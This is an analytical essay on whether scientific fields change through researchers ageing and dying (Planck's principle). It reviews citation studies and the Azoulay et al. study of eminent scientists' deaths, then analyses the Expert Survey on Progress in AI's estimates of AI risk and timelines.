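Scientists who cite old work may just be indifferent to new ideas, or too busy for them. Cui and his colleagues make the stronger claim that ageing scientists actively defend their fields against newcomers. They used software to sort 236 million citations by purpose, such as giving background, using a method, or comparing and contrasting results, and counted the last kind as critical. Scholars were more likely to direct critical citations at teams younger than themselves, and the proportion of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 per cent over a thirty-year career.

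"Compare or contrast" is a broad definition of criticism that could include a sentence noting that an earlier study used mice while this one used rats. Of the analysed papers, 43 per cent had at least one compare-or-contrast citation, and papers with more references are also more likely to contain one by chance. According to the dataset page for Cui, Lin and colleagues' *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, the researchers had 20,000 citations labelled by hand for their later work, using a stricter definition that covers explicit criticism, refutation and the acknowledgement of limitations.

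That later work appeared in *Science* in May 2026, covers 12.5 million scholars, and separates novelty from disruption, which earlier studies ran together. In this study, a novel paper combines earlier work that nobody had connected before. A disruptive paper displaces earlier work, so that people who cite it stop citing the papers it built on. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports that novelty rises with years since a scientist's first publication and disruption falls.

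Lingfei Wu, a co-author, offers this as a reason the evidence on Planck's idea has been so mixed. He told Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, that older people are "not less creative, they are just creative differently". Evans told Steimer, more bluntly, that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

The data support Wu's version better. A falling disruption score means that a scientist's papers replace older ones less often, but it doesn't show that the scientist rejects new work by others.

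More worryingly, older scientists may influence what younger ones cite. The team compared preprints, the versions that authors post before review, with the final articles and found signs that older reviewers push younger authors to cite older work. Older heads of research groups seem to have a similar effect on their juniors. If so, senior scientists partly shape the habits of younger ones, and comparing age groups understates how much the older group matters.

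### Using an idea and believing it

None of these studies measures whether anyone thinks a theory is true. A researcher can use an idea without believing it. Planck took up Boltzmann's methods as a last resort, which is a good reason to use a method but only an indirect reason to accept the theory behind it. And a sixty-year-old expert on fossil snails might accept plate tectonics within a week of reading about it but never have a reason to cite it.

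Using a new idea also takes more effort than believing it. To use one, a scientist may have to learn techniques, buy equipment and abandon projects, and older scientists have less time left to benefit from that work. Believing a theory takes a few hours of reading and perhaps some embarrassment. If so, age should affect what scientists do more than what they think. The evidence is at least consistent with that, since younger biomedical researchers are quicker to build on new ideas, while older earth scientists were quicker to endorse plate tectonics. But the first result comes from a comparison across millions of papers and the second concerns a single theory, so this explanation is more a conjecture than a finding.

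An engineer can come to believe that a technology is dangerous without changing what she cites or which methods she uses. Large databases of papers are therefore a poor guide to beliefs about a technology's future, and the small historical studies, despite their faults, are more relevant.

### Age, commitment and position

Studies of papers shed some light on Kuhn's distinction between being young and being new. In the million careers that Cui and his colleagues analysed, the references of scientists whose most successful paper came in their first five years aged faster than those of scientists who succeeded late. Scientists who moved to another institution, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited more recent work than those who didn't. People of the same career age thus behaved differently depending on how tied they were to their early work. The researchers say they cannot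 identify causes, and curious people may be more inclined to move. Still, these patterns are what one would expect if commitment to earlier work explains much of the resistance that people attribute to age.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which scientists judged research ideas suggested by an AI system and said how willing they would be to adopt them. Senior scientists were willing to adopt fewer. The difference varied by field, and senior social scientists accounted for most of the apparent resistance in the social sciences. Scientists in general preferred ideas that resembled their own earlier work, even when the analysis controlled for how good they thought each idea was. Because scientists accumulate work as they age, this preference could look like growing resistance to new ideas.

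A scientist's position in the field also matters, but it can either increase or reduce resistance. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which examines the rise of deep learning, supports a variant of Planck's principle in which the position and influence of established scientists, more than their age, slow a field down. These scientists have the most invested in the old approach and set the research agenda. Yet in plate tectonics, a secure position seems to have made it easier to accept the new theory. Perhaps security makes scientists more open to a new theory unless their reputations depend on the old one, in which case it makes them more resistant. Testing this would require data on what each scientist stood to lose, for which year of birth is a crude substitute.

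Age also affects whose ideas people adopt. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of biomedical research, finds that young innovators' ideas spread the most among scientists close to them in the collaboration network, while mid-career innovators' ideas spread the most among scientists farther away. A young scientist with a good idea may therefore wait years for acceptance because few people know her, and the delay would look like resistance even if everyone who heard the idea liked it.

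### Following the same people

The evidence above concerns differences between people of different ages at one time, or changes in their habits. Few studies follow a whole creative field for decades and measure how much of its change came from its existing members. Sobchuk and Beheim did this for novelists, partly because novelists usually work alone, so their individual contributions are easier to identify. They analysed 23,162 works of fiction in English by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. They used software to sort each book's words into topics, then calculated how much of each topic's rise or fall came from new authors, departing authors and authors who changed their subjects.

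The researchers first tested the method on 10,000 simulated authors. In one simulation, writers who began their careers around a certain year favoured a topic for life, and the method correctly attributed its rise to newcomers. In another, an event such as a war made authors of every age take up the topic at once, and the method correctly attributed the rise to individual change. When they applied the method to the real books, they found that turnover had a stronger effect than individual change, and that the arrival of new authors had almost twice the effect of the departure of old ones.

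The size of that result depends on the baseline. Sobchuk and Beheim compare new authors with the whole field at the earlier date. In the invented field whose mean estimate rose by 6.8 points, changed minds would account for only 1.6 points under their formula, instead of 4.0. The gap is smaller in slow-growing fields.

Novels also differ from scientific theories because nobody can prove a novelist's subject wrong, so novelists have less reason to abandon a subject than physicists have to abandon a refuted theory. The study shows that a field can change mainly through turnover, but it is unclear how far this applies to a profession that argues about evidence. Beliefs about a risk that nobody can yet observe may fall somewhere between novelists' subjects and scientific theories.

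### How much does age explain?

Diamond's estimate, the best available, is that age accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in whether scientists accept a theory, with younger scientists more likely to accept it. The Darwin study is probably compatible with this, but the evidence from plate tectonics points the other way. The evidence that younger scientists lead in using new ideas is much stronger, though the differences between fields and between individuals are large compared with the age difference. Sobchuk and Beheim cite a review that calls the evidence on Planck's principle "generally mixed". They think researchers disagree partly because some count only the arrival of new scientists and others only deaths and retirements, and partly because some periods favour newcomers more than others do. Young physicists made many of the great discoveries of the early twentieth century,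 but that may have had more to do with physics at the time than with their youth.

An age effect of this size can't lower overall acceptance much in a field with few veterans. Cui and his colleagues found that in 2015 only 13 per cent of computer scientists had been publishing for twenty years or more, compared with 23 per cent of social scientists. If those veteran computer scientists were 22 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to accept a new idea (the gap between older and younger scientists in the bell-curve example), they would lower acceptance across the field by only about 3 points.

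But these tests cover only people who were already working when a theory appeared, not those who first learned it as students. Even if sixty-year-olds and thirty-year-olds resist a new theory equally, the field can still change as students who learned it from textbooks arrive. An age effect close to zero therefore doesn't show how much of the change comes from turnover.

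## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies?

According to the gatekeeping claim, older scientists can hold a field back even if they are as open to persuasion as younger ones, because other researchers stay out of the field while they dominate it. One death barely changes a field's average opinion by itself. If 100 researchers put a risk at 10 per cent on average, losing one who put it at zero raises the average by about 0.1 percentage points. So if a field does change much after a leading scientist dies, it must be because the researchers who remain or arrive start to behave differently.

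In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists in the United States. They found that each scientist's former co-authors published less in those subfields, while researchers who had never worked with the scientist published more in them.

### What collaborators lose

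Earlier work on these deaths had focused on the harm to the stars' co-authors. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, found that surviving co-authors' output dropped after a star died, especially if the work they did without the star covered similar subjects to the star's own. This suggests that they had lost a source of ideas as well as a well-connected colleague.

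The 2010 study included only scientists who had worked with the star, at least casually, so the economists couldn't separate the effect of knowing the star from the effect of working on the same questions. They also couldn't see what happened to rivals and strangers, whom the gatekeeping claim is mostly about. The 2019 study starts from research topics instead of people, so it can count papers by anyone working on the star's topics.

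### Choosing the stars and their subfields

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 per cent of the relevant workforce. A scientist could qualify by meeting any of eight criteria. Some were based on a whole career, such as holding at least 17 patents or ranking in the top 5 per cent for grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research. Others were based on early promise, such as winning a prestigious prize in the first two years of running a laboratory.

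They took everyone in this group who died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants. They call these 452 deaths premature, meaning only that the scientists were still active. The median age at death was 61, and ages ranged from 34 to 91. Of the 452, 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly, and the cause is unknown for nearly all the others.

The economists then defined each star's field using the "related articles" function of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. The function compares the words in titles and abstracts, along with keywords that professional indexers assign. It ignores citations and co-authorship, which would have caused trouble because a star's death can change both. For each paper on which the star was last author in the final five years of life, the related articles formed one subfield.

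Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who studied yeast at the University of California, San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. In his last five years he was last author on 12 papers, each of which defines a subfield. One of these papers, published in *Science* in 1998, was about how budding yeast forms spores, and PubMed found 72 articles related to it. Only eight of the 72 had an author who was a past or current collaborator of Herskowitz.

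The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total, and a typical subfield contained about 58 papers by the time its star died. Half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers. A subfield in this study is therefore closer to a single research question than to a discipline like genetics.

### The comparison

Research questions go in and out of fashion even when no star dies, so the economists needed to estimate what would have happened to each subfield if its star had lived. For each paper by a star who had died, they looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be at a similar stage of their careers. One match for the yeast paper was a study of the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, also published in *Science*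 in 1998. The economists dropped about a quarter of the dead stars' papers because they had no suitable match. The matching produced 31,142 control subfields, roughly ten for each subfield that lost a star.

They then compared the change in each group after the death, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose strangers to the star publish 10 papers a year in the star's subfield before the death and 8.7 afterwards, while the control subfields go from 10 to 8. Output has fallen in both groups, but in the star's subfield it is about 9 per cent higher than if it had followed the controls.

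The actual formula for the expected number of papers in a subfield each year is

papers = exp(β1 × After + β2 × After × Died + age + year + subfield)

"After" is 1 in the years following the death and 0 before it. Each control subfield is assigned the death date of the star it is matched to, so β1 measures any change common to both groups after that date. "Died" is 1 only for subfields whose star died, so β2 measures the effect of the death. The last three terms account for the subfield's age, the growth of science from year to year, and fixed differences between subfields. The economists excluded the star's own papers because losing them would automatically lower the count.

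### Fewer papers from friends, more from strangers

Papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the controls. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 per cent, the same figure as in the 2018 revision of Azoulay and colleagues' working paper. The standard errors imply 95 per cent ranges of about 11 to 29 per cent for the fall and 2.5 to 15 per cent for the rise. Total output rose by an estimated 5.2 per cent, but the range runs from slightly below zero to 11 per cent, so it may not have changed.

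These three results are consistent because collaborators wrote only about 11 per cent of the papers in a typical subfield. The weighted sum 0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6 is 5.4, close to the 5.2 per cent that the economists estimated directly.

The effect built up gradually. Five years after the death, the extra papers from non-collaborators fully offset the drop in papers from collaborators. In the years before the death, the star's subfields and the controls followed similar trends, as expected if the matching worked. Grants shifted in the same way as papers, with NIH awards falling by about 23 per cent for collaborators and rising by about 12 per cent for non-collaborators.

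In their abstract, Azoulay and colleagues call the outsiders' contributions a "surge", which is a strong word for the increase they found. Output in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but more slowly where a star had died. Some of the decline comes from the method, because PubMed finds the most related articles close to the date of the original paper. The average subfield received 3.3 papers a year from non-collaborators, so an 8.6 per cent increase is about one extra paper every three and a half years, or about two a year across the seven subfields of an average star.

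The extra papers were unusually influential, though. Non-collaborators published 38 per cent more papers that later ranked in the top 1 per cent of all biomedical papers by citations, with a range of 17 to 61 per cent. The number of papers in the bottom three-quarters hardly changed. The average subfield had only about 1.3 top papers by the time of the death, so even a large percentage increase is a fraction of a paper.

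Most of the growth was in papers close to the subfield's central topics. But the number of papers that cited none of the subfield's existing literature rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that cited at least some of it did not increase. The newcomers also cited more recent work. They appear to have brought ideas from elsewhere to questions that researchers in the star's field were already studying.

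### Who the newcomers were

Azoulay and colleagues report in their online appendix that, after a star's death, papers by scientists who had never published in any of the star's subfields rose by about 12 per cent. Papers by those who had published there a little rose by 10 per cent. Papers by those who had worked there heavily did not increase, so the growth did not come from the star's direct competitors.

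Most of the newcomers were established scientists who moved in from other subfields. Only about 1 per cent of the papers in these subfields had a first-time author, too few to say whether beginners' papers increased after a death. In Kuhn's phrase, the newcomers were "so new" but not necessarily "so young". Their arrival counts as turnover, but not the kind Planck described, in which a new generation grows up with the truth.

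The economists found that newcomers didn't write more papers overall, so their papers in the dead star's subfields replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. A disproportionate number of the newcomers were future stars. Papers by authors who would later join a national academy or win a prestigious investigator post rose by about 23 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for authors who never did.

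### How firm is the result?

The economists reran the analysis in many ways. The table shows some of the versions from the article and its appendix. All of them cover papers by non-collaborators, and the ranges are calculated from the standard errors.

| Version of the analysis | Change after the death | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | +8.6% | +2.5% to +14.9% |
| Star died after an illness | +13.7% | +5.5% to +22.4% |
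| Star died suddenly | +2.6% | −6.6% to +12.8% |
| Star died before 61 | +11.4% | +2.8% to +20.7% |
| Star died at 61 or older | +0.9% | −6.9% to +9.3% |
| One control per subfield | +5.0% | −1.7% to +12.3% |
| Much larger subfields | +12.7% | +7.1% to +18.6% |
| All of a star's subfields combined | +28.3% | +15.2% to +42.9% |

Every version gives an increase, so the direction is fairly secure, but the size is not. Azoulay and colleagues describe the results for combined subfields as very similar to the main ones, but the increase is 28 per cent, more than three times the main estimate of 8.6 per cent. The fall in collaborators' papers also shrinks to about 11 per cent, and the evidence no longer rules out the possibility that there was no fall.

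Sudden deaths are a cleaner test because a scientist who knows she is dying can prepare a successor, which the economists call "intellectual estate planning", and her subfields may change in other ways during her illness. After sudden deaths, the rise in non-collaborators' papers is small and could easily be zero. But the rise in their top papers is about the same after both kinds of death (36 per cent after sudden ones and 40 per cent after illnesses). Sudden deaths seem to have affected the kind of papers non-collaborators published more than the number.

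The split by age weakens the study's support for Planck, because the deaths of stars aged 61 or older made almost no difference. These deaths may still have some effect, since the data included fewer such subfields and the range of uncertainty includes the main result, but the study provides no positive evidence that the death of an elderly leader opens up a field. One possible explanation is that older stars' influence had already faded and outsiders had started to arrive while they were still alive.

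When the economists used one control per subfield instead of ten, the increase was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which is reasonable because the range is wide, though the estimate is also lower. They also considered whether newcomers might have caused the deaths, since the stress of being challenged could give a star a heart attack. Excluding deaths from heart attacks made the increase slightly larger.

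### Do stars block rivals or put them off?

A scientist with the kind of authority that Planck complained of may turn down rivals' papers and grant applications, or rivals may expect rejection and never apply.

The more popular explanation is that stars block other researchers' work. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman joked in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) that after a rejection it is "very comforting to imagine there's some evildoer behind the scenes". The data largely support his scepticism. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that assess grant applications, and only three edited journals. The results hardly changed when the economists excluded these stars from the analysis.

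That rules out control through those posts, but a star who doesn't edit a journal can still influence the field by reviewing papers anonymously, advising hiring committees and writing references. The study has no data on these activities.

Azoulay and colleagues think that the mere presence of a dominant figure puts outsiders off. If so, the death of a more eminent star should attract more outsiders. After the deaths of stars with above-median NIH funding, non-collaborators' papers rose by about 18 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for stars with less funding. For stars with above- and below-median citations, the figures were 13 and 4 per cent. Going by the standard errors, only the gap for funding is clearly too large to be chance. A result in the appendix doesn't fit the explanation, since the increase was only about 3 per cent, and could be zero, for the most decorated stars, the members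 of the national academies and investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

Nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. An eminent scientist with a large, well-funded laboratory might solve the best problems first, leaving outsiders little to gain by joining in. The scientist's death would then leave good problems unsolved, and outsiders would arrive even if they had never been afraid of the scientist. The appendix gives this reading some support. Among highly cited stars, the increase was larger where the star's work had been more up to date than the rest of the subfield's. By one measure, based on how recent the papers' keywords were, it was 21 per cent where the star was ahead and 6.5 per cent where the star was behind. The larger increase therefore followed the deaths of stars who were not clinging to outdated ideas, although the newcomers arrived mostly in subfields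 where activity had been slowing down.

### Subfields that stayed closed

Outsiders didn't enter every field. The economists looked at three kinds of barrier, studying only the more highly cited stars because their deaths had larger effects.

In intellectually tight subfields, researchers work on nearly the same questions with the same methods. After a leading scientist's death, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by 22 per cent in subfields where papers were less alike, and by 7 per cent where they were more alike. When the economists instead measured tightness by how often papers cited others in the same subfield, the gap was smaller, with rises of 17 per cent in looser subfields and 10 per cent in tighter ones.

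Close-knit subfields were also harder to enter. The economists measured cliquishness by how often two scientists who shared a co-author had also written together. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 per cent in the less cliquish subfields and by 7 per cent in the more cliquish ones.

The star's surviving collaborators could also control resources that the star had not controlled. The number of papers by outsiders rose by 19 per cent in subfields where these collaborators received a smaller share of the NIH funding, and by 9 per cent where they received a larger share. It seemed to fall where several collaborators had sat on grant panels, but this estimate covers few subfields and is very imprecise.

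These comparisons point in the same direction, but most of the differences could be due to chance. They are also only correlations, because the economists did not choose at random which subfields would be cliquish. For less cited stars, some of the results reverse, with outsiders' papers increasing more where the stars' collaborators had sat on grant panels. It is plausible that a star's friends can keep newcomers out after the star dies, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that newcomers arrive.

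### What the study can't show about belief

The study counts papers, grants and citations, which are only indirect evidence of belief, as they are in the studies of age. A collaborator who stopped publishing on the subject, for example, might still hold the star's views. So the study can't show how much a field's opinion changed, or how much of any change came from conversion rather than turnover.

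The study also covers only biomedicine, which Azoulay and colleagues chose partly because most of its research takes place within a settled framework. They suspect that ignoring a true scientific revolution, such as the ones Planck lived through, would put scientists at a disadvantage, and that one person's standing matters more in ordinary research, where no result is decisive. The newcomers' papers don't look revolutionary either. After a death, moderately disruptive papers increased, while the most disruptive papers, which displace the work they build on, and the least disruptive ones did not.

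The researchers could identify only authors who worked at American medical schools or held NIH grants, so they would have counted a star's co-author at a company or foreign university as a non-collaborator. If foreign co-authors' output fell as American co-authors' did, this error makes the measured increase too small.

New directions are also not necessarily better. Citations show that other scientists used a paper, which is some evidence of quality, but fashionable mistakes also attract citations. In their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues argue only that stars hold on to their positions "a bit too long", and say they are not arguing that stars are "a net negative for scientific progress". In the published article, which is even more cautious, they draw no policy conclusions and suggest that gatekeeping might help a young field to build on shared assumptions, and that the chance to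 lead a field might encourage scientists to take risks.

### Checks by other researchers

Azoulay and colleagues put their data in a public archive in December 2019, so anyone can rerun the calculations. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) used the same subfields for a different purpose. It controls for star deaths, citing the earlier finding that subfields receive more citations after a star dies. This shows that other researchers take the result seriously, but the 2023 paper isn't an independent test because it starts from the same stars and matched controls.

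A test in another discipline would need a different group of scientists and a way to define subfields without using citations. This was possible in biomedicine because professional indexers label each paper by content. Azoulay and colleagues expect subfields to overlap much more in sciences with large collaborative projects, which would make the effect of a single death harder to isolate. Mathematicians, by contrast, often work alone, and outsiders might move easily in and out of their subjects while the leading figures are alive.

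### Would it carry over to machine learning?

The result would apply to machine learning only if a leading scientist's reputation were what kept outsiders away. That could be true in biomedicine, where the other barriers to entry are fairly low. Azoulay chose to study the life sciences partly because a new biologist with a good idea can set up a laboratory more easily than a physicist can, according to Inside Higher Ed. The largest machine learning experiments, however, need computing power that a few companies own. If a leading scientist at one of these companies died, the company would still own the computers and decide who used them next.

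The economists expect insiders to take over where research depends on scarce equipment. Their data allow a rough check, since large clinical trials also need expensive infrastructure. After a leading scientist died, non-collaborators' papers rose by 9 per cent in subfields that depended on such trials and by 10 per cent in the others. This mildly supports generalising the findings, but the estimate for clinical trials is imprecise, and a hospital network is a poor stand-in for a company with trade secrets and shareholders. The economists leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, where market signals help to decide which problems people work on. Cheaper parts of machine learning, such as theory or the testing of publicly released models, resemble the life sciences more closely.

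When new researchers enter a field quickly, any such effect is harder to see and matters less. A field growing by 20 per cent a year adds 8.6 per cent in under six months, so a leading figure would have to deter a great many people to make a difference. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* suggests that influential researchers may have slowed the rise of deep learning, but that dispute was about methods, not risk.

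Deference would also have to affect what people believe about AI risk, or at least what they admit to believing. A junior researcher might avoid writing a paper about AI risk because a famous professor considers the subject silly, but still say in an anonymous survey that she is worried. The professor's death might then lead to more papers about AI risk without changing the survey answers.

Even if AI research responded to the deaths of leading scientists exactly as biomedicine does, concern about AI risk could rise or fall. Leading machine learning scientists disagree publicly about AI risk, so newcomers can find a prominent scientist on either side. A prominent sceptic's death might encourage worried researchers to speak up, and a prominent worrier's death might do the opposite.

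Deaths are also less useful as a natural experiment in a field where most people arrived recently and are still in mid-career. Many more stars leave universities for companies than die, but those who leave can still recruit, review papers and give interviews. Moving to a company reduces some of a scientist's influence over a field and may increase the rest, so researchers can't use these moves the way the biomedical study used deaths.

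## How have machine learning researchers' views on AI risk changed since 2016?

The longest record of machine learning researchers' views on AI risk is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Over that period, researchers came to expect very capable AI much sooner. Their estimates of the risk also rose, though probably by less than the most quoted figure, the median, suggests. Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

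### How the survey works

For each round of ESPAI, AI Impacts emails people who published in the previous year in leading peer-reviewed AI conferences and journals. A student who co-wrote one paper counts as much as a professor who wrote ten. Each round draws a fresh sample, so the headline figures can't show how much of a shift in views comes from researchers changing their minds and how much from people joining or leaving the field. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those in the two earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

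AI Impacts gives each person a random subset of the questions because the questionnaire is long. It also words some questions in several ways and gives each wording to a different group, which makes the effect of wording measurable. Two ESPAI figures for "the risk" may therefore be answers to different questions.

AI Impacts introduced its most quoted question, called the "main wording" below, in 2022. Respondents give the probability that future progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They can type any number, and the question sets no deadline. In the nearest equivalent from 2016, respondents divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022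 and 2023.

The survey also covers high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Round | Respondents | Venues | Response rate | Year of 50% chance of HLMI | Extinction or disempowerment, main wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | NeurIPS, ICML | 21% | 2061 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | NeurIPS, ICML | 17% | 2059 | Median 5% |
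| 2023 | 2,778 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 15% | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | The same six | 10% | 2042 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main machine learning conferences, AAAI and IJCAI cover AI in general, and JMLR is a journal. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures here come from a report on that publication by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

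### Human-level machines, sooner

In 2016, researchers put the 50 per cent date for HLMI 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they put it 18 years away. Almost all of the change came after 2022. The date moved by only two years between the first two rounds, then by 17 years in the next two and a half. (The 2023 paper's own recalculation puts the drop between 2022 and 2023 at 13 years instead of 12.)

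These dates are calculated from respondents' answers, so no respondent necessarily gave any of them. Some respondents give the years by which they think HLMI will have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. Others give the probability that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average passes 50 per cent.

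In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the result depends heavily on how the question is asked. When asked for a year, the median respondent put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 20 years away. When asked for a probability, the median respondent gave only 30 per cent at 20 years and didn't reach 50 per cent until 40 years. This difference of about 20 years is four times the shift between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

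AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the 50 per cent date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. Adamczewski's preferred analysis, which combines the two questions and uses medians instead of means, gives 2073. He also finds wide disagreement, with a quarter of researchers putting the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 per cent and another quarter putting it above 60 per cent.

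The direction of change is more reliable than any of the dates. AI Impacts asked both questions in each recent survey round, and although the answers were very different, both moved earlier twice in a row. The date for occupations fell from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

Earlier forecast dates for HLMI don't by themselves imply more risk. The main risk question has no deadline, so someone who thinks advanced AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe can move their forecast of its arrival from 2059 to 2042 and still answer 5 per cent. They should raise their estimate only if they think earlier arrival leaves too little time to make the technology safe. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 12 years earlier, while the median risk estimate under the main wording stayed at 5 per cent.

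### How a median can double

People asked for a small, uncertain probability tend to give round numbers. Many answer 5 or 10 per cent, so the median is usually one of the two. If opinion shifts upwards gradually, the median tends to stay at 5 per cent until half of the respondents answer 10 or more, and then jump to 10.

If 49 of 100 researchers answer 10 per cent or more and 51 answer 5 per cent or less, with several at exactly 5, the median is 5 per cent. If two of those at 5 per cent change their answers to 10, the median doubles to 10 per cent, while the mean rises by 0.1 percentage points.

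ESPAI respondents were close to this tipping point before 2024. In the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording, gave advanced AI at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the share was 51 per cent when the answers to three wordings were pooled. If the share for the main wording was similar, the net change since 2023 was at most about 13 researchers in every 100, and it may have been only one or two.

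Differences between question wordings are as large as the rise from 2023 to 2024. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 per cent both times, twice the median for the main wording. Yet the main wording covers any such outcome caused by progress in AI, including loss of control, so the narrower outcome can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but mentioning loss of control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. In 2023, a version limited to the next 100 years had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent, while the loss-of-control version had a mean of 19.4 per cent. Comparing a 2023 figure for one wording with a 2024 figure for another could therefore show a rise, a fall or no change.

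The mean avoids the jump, but it depends largely on a minority of very worried respondents. In the pooled 2024 answers, the mean was 18.2 per cent, and 26 per cent of researchers gave 25 per cent or more. If those below 10 per cent averaged 3, and those between 10 and 25 averaged 13, the most worried quarter must have averaged about 52 per cent and contributed about three-quarters of the mean. The 2.1-point rise under the main wording could reflect a small increase in most people's estimates, or about four people in every hundred going from 5 to 55 per cent.

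The rise could also be partly chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the main wording in 2023. If about half of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions in 2024 saw this one, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 22 points, the 95 per cent range for the rise runs from about zero to 4 points. The standard deviation is a guess, but a reasonable one for answers with a long upper tail. A small increase is more likely than none, but the figures rule out a large one among the kind of researchers who answer the survey.

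Support for safety research rose earlier and more clearly. In 2016, 49 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority. The figure was 69 per cent in 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. Most of the rise came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and before researchers began to predict much earlier dates for HLMI. Researchers can want more safety research without believing there is a serious risk of extinction, since the research also covers ordinary failures. But the rise suggests that many had started to take the subject more seriously, even though their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent.

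### Who answered

The mix of researchers who answer ESPAI has changed between rounds. In 2023 the survey expanded from two venues to six, which added researchers from parts of AI outside the machine learning conferences. For example, if NeurIPS and ICML authors had raised their average estimate from 13 to 17 per cent since 2022, and authors at the four new venues averaged 12 per cent and made up two-fifths of the larger sample, the survey's mean would have risen from 13 to 15 per cent, only half the increase among the original group. If the new authors had been more worried than the original group, the mean would have overstated the increase. Comparing only the NeurIPS and ICML authors in each round avoids this problem. The problem doesn't affect the rise between 2023 and 2024, because both rounds used the same six venues.

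Non-response could affect every comparison. The response rate fell in each round, from 21 per cent to 10, and people who reply may care more about the future of AI than people who don't. A falling response rate can then look like growing concern. Suppose that 15 of every 100 people invited in 2023 replied, with a mean answer of 16.2 per cent, and that the five least interested, who had averaged 12 per cent, did not reply a year later. The remaining ten would average (15 × 16.2 − 5 × 12) / 10 = 18.3 per cent. This would reproduce the whole increase in the mean without anyone changing their answer.

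Nobody knows whether this happened. The difference it requires, between 12 per cent and 18.3 per cent, is not very large, but it is also possible that the people who stopped replying were typical of the rest, or more worried. AI Impacts took steps to limit non-response bias in 2023 and found no sign of it among people who skipped individual questions. But that check covers only people who had started the survey, and most of the selection happens before that. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a separate survey of researchers on whether AI systems could have experiences, drew its sample in much the same way as ESPAI, offered the equivalent of 50 dollars, and described its topic in the invitation only as AI. Only 6.2 per cent of those invited took part, but 86 per cent of those who took part finished.

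Self-selection can produce big differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject, using a question adapted from ESPAI's main wording. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' 16.2 per cent. The audience also differed from the researchers in other ways, and the survey came more than two years later and asked people to choose from bands instead of giving any number. Still, people who choose to attend an event on AI existential risk are plainly not representative of any other group.

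It is not obvious which way ESPAI is biased. Sceptics of the survey usually suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be true, because a person who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more reason to hope for great benefits and to fear disaster.

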